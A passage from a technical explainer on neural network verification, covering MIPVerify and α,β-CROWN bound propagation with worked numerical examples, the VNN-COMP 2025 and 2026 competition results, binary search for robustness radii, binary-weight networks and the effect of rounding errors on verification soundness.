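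A complete verifier can leave images undecided when its time is limited. On the network with 500 ReLUs, MIPVerify ran for up to 20 minutes per image and established only that between 14.36% and 30.81% of the images were vulnerable. An incomplete verifier designed for that type of network had proved 372 of the undecided images robust.

The largest network was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 units, and MIPVerify ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But this network had been trained with certified bounds and misclassified 72.93% of unperturbed test images, so an accurate network of the same size might be harder to verify. On small networks, where a direct comparison was possible, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

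### Bound propagation on graphics processors

Linear programming solvers are hard to run efficiently on a graphics processor (GPU), and branch and bound may call one thousands of times, so the leading verifier today, α,β-CROWN, avoids linear programs for most of its work. It bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these lines into the later layers until the output has a lower bound linear in the input. Computing the minimum of this bound over a box of inputs takes only multiplication and addition.

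In the example with radius 0.7, the pre-activation of h₂ lies between −1.2 and 0.2, and the upper edge of the triangle gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ + 0.7)/7. Substituting this into the output gives

y ≥ 2 − x₁ − x₂ − 2(x₁ + 0.7)/7 = 1.8 − (9/7)x₁ − x₂.

Its minimum over the box is 1.8 − 0.7 × (16/7) = 0.2, the same value the linear program for the triangle gives. The property therefore holds. This calculation resembles the formula for ILP's first round, but here the linear function is a guaranteed lower bound rather than an extrapolation from one region.

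When a ReLU's output raises y, the calculation uses a line below the graph. Any line z = αẑ with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best α varies from case to case. The verifier adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound, which is why its name includes "α".

The "β" refers to the constraints that branching adds. Suppose the verifier has split on h₂ in the box of radius 1 and is examining the branch where h₂ is off. The output is 2 − x₁ − x₂, whose minimum over the box is 0. The branch also requires x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0. Adding β(x₁ − 0.5) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the output anywhere in the branch, so the minimum of the new expression over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the expression becomes 1.5 − x₂. Its minimum is 0.5, so the verifier finds the true minimum in ILP's region without solving a linear program.

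Zhou, Chavez and colleagues use the constraints from branching differently in *Clip-and-Verify*, to shrink the set of inputs that a branch has to cover. In the branch above, x₁ ≤ 0.5 removes a quarter of the box. The α,β-CROWN team says that this more than halved the total running time when verifying a type of stability certificate for controllers. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses an MILP after computing tight bounds by propagation.

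### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Developers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). A tool receives 10 points for each property that it correctly proves or refutes and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, so a complete method that times out scores the same as an incomplete method that returns "unknown". The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

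*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools. The table covers the main track, which had 16 benchmarks and a maximum score of 1,600.

| Tool | Score | Answers "holds" | Answers "violated" | Incorrect or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
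| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

NeuralSAT combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, which learn from failed branches to avoid repeating them. PyRAT and CORA push zonotopes (symmetric polytopes) through the network. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on GPUs.

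The last row is the most relevant to ILP. SobolBox samples inputs, improves the best ones by local optimisation, and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. The output range it finds can be too small but never too large, and the same kind of error makes "holds" unreliable when it relies on ILP's estimate. Most of SobolBox's "holds" answers went unchallenged, but it also had by far the most incorrect results. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by a tiny margin, the number of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. SobolBox is a different algorithm, so these figures do not predict ILP's error rate.

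The organisers know the answers to two of the benchmarks in advance. SAT ReLU has 100 logic problems rewritten as ReLU networks, half with a solution and half without. In SoundnessBench every property is false, but its designers hid the counterexamples from attacks such as PGD, so a "holds" answer probably indicates a bug. A third benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. A complete verifier should give the same answer for both versions but take longer on the second. ILP's answer, however, can change when a redundant ReLU adds a boundary to the region.

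In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list α,β-CROWN in first place. Its team had already claimed the title for every year from 2021 to 2025. PyRAT came third, NeuralSAT fourth and NNV fifth.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and a GPU version of branch and bound.

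SuperSimple, which came ninth, runs PGD to look for a counterexample and then tries incomplete bound propagation, without branching. It still finished ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier that took part in only 12 benchmarks. Its developer built it partly to test which benchmarks have become too easy.

A ranking of verifiers can hide how much they differ on individual problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement each other more than any one dominates the rest. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both performed competitively on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems the other did not.

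The 2026 benchmarks range from the smallest SAT ReLU networks, with about 100 parameters, to the image classifier VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. These are the sizes of the networks given to the tools, and a tool may solve only the easiest properties of a large network. Some VGGNet-16 properties, for example, allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. The TinyImageNet benchmark is closer to ordinary robustness verification. It uses one residual network with 3.6 million parameters and allows 100 seconds for each of 200 images.

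Progress is easier to see on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

### Finding a distance by binary search

Competition tools check whether a property holds on a box of fixed size, whereas ILP and MIPVerify return a distance. Binary search over the box size can turn the yes-or-no results into a distance. In the example, ILP gives an upper bound of 1.5 on ρ, so the search can start with the range from 0 to 1.5 and test its midpoint, 0.75. The property is violated there because the corner of the box reaches the decision boundary. The search then tests 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.65625, and the property holds at all three. After these four tests, ρ must be above 0.65625 and at most 0.75. Eleven tests in total would narrow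 the range to less than 0.001.

This can be faster than minimising the distance directly, because small boxes leave fewer ReLUs undecided. In the example, no ReLU is undecided at a radius of 0.5 or less. A counterexample is also more useful than a bare "violated" result, because the upper end of the range can drop straight to the counterexample's distance.

A test that reaches its time limit changes neither the largest verified radius nor the smallest radius with a known counterexample. The search can try other radii, but the gap between these two may remain wide. Bosman and colleagues collect the largest verified radii for many images and call the result a robustness distribution. When many tests time out, that distribution reflects the verifier's limits as well as the network's robustness. Verified radii are biased low, whereas ILP's distances ρ̂ are biased high, so a distribution of ρ̂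 would lie too far to the right.

### Networks with binary values

Some networks save memory and energy by restricting their weights or unit outputs to −1 and 1. Instead of a ReLU, a unit uses the sign of its pre-activation. An integer program can represent this directly. With bounds l below 0 and u above 0, the constraints are

z = 2δ − 1 and l(1 − δ) ≤ ẑ ≤ uδ.

If δ = 1, the output is 1 and the pre-activation lies between 0 and u. If δ = 0, the output is −1 and the pre-activation lies between l and 0.

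ILP fails on a network whose hidden units all work this way. Fixing the activation pattern fixes every hidden value, so the scores are constant throughout the region and the label cannot change. For a correctly labelled reference input, ILP's linear program therefore never has a solution, and ILP always returns "unknown". A complete integer program avoids this problem because it can change δ.

The competition includes three networks of this type, which recognise traffic signs. Their most accurate version labels 96.45% of German signs correctly and has about 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them binary. The benchmark tests three images per network with changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 pixel values, for a total of 45 properties. Each property has a time limit of 480 seconds.

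### Rounding errors

The definitions of "sound" and "complete" assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with limited precision. Liu and colleagues explicitly leave this issue out of their survey. Rounding can push a verifier's computed lower bound above the true one and make a proof of "holds" wrong. The network also rounds its values when it runs, so a correct proof about the mathematical function may not apply to the deployed program.

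In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one computer but satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. NNV and nnenum swapped places between the two rankings.

However, any tolerance changes the property being checked. In the example network with a radius of 0.74998, the lowest output in the box is 3 − 4 × 0.74998 = 0.00008, so the property holds. If the organisers accepted outputs up to 0.0001 as violations, the corner of the box with this output would count as a counterexample. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received points for refuting it.

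For 2026, Ladner and colleagues introduced stricter rules. A counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overrides any "holds" result. If the output falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against the other tools. This makes the scoring reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds its results.

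ILP's solutions are usually points where two labels have equal scores, so they would often fall into the doubtful category unless the search requires a margin between the scores.

A wrong "holds" answer is harder to detect because there is no single input to test it on. PyRAT addresses the problem by accounting for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN offers a choice of 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit option reduces rounding errors but does not eliminate them. A more general remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require every "holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check.
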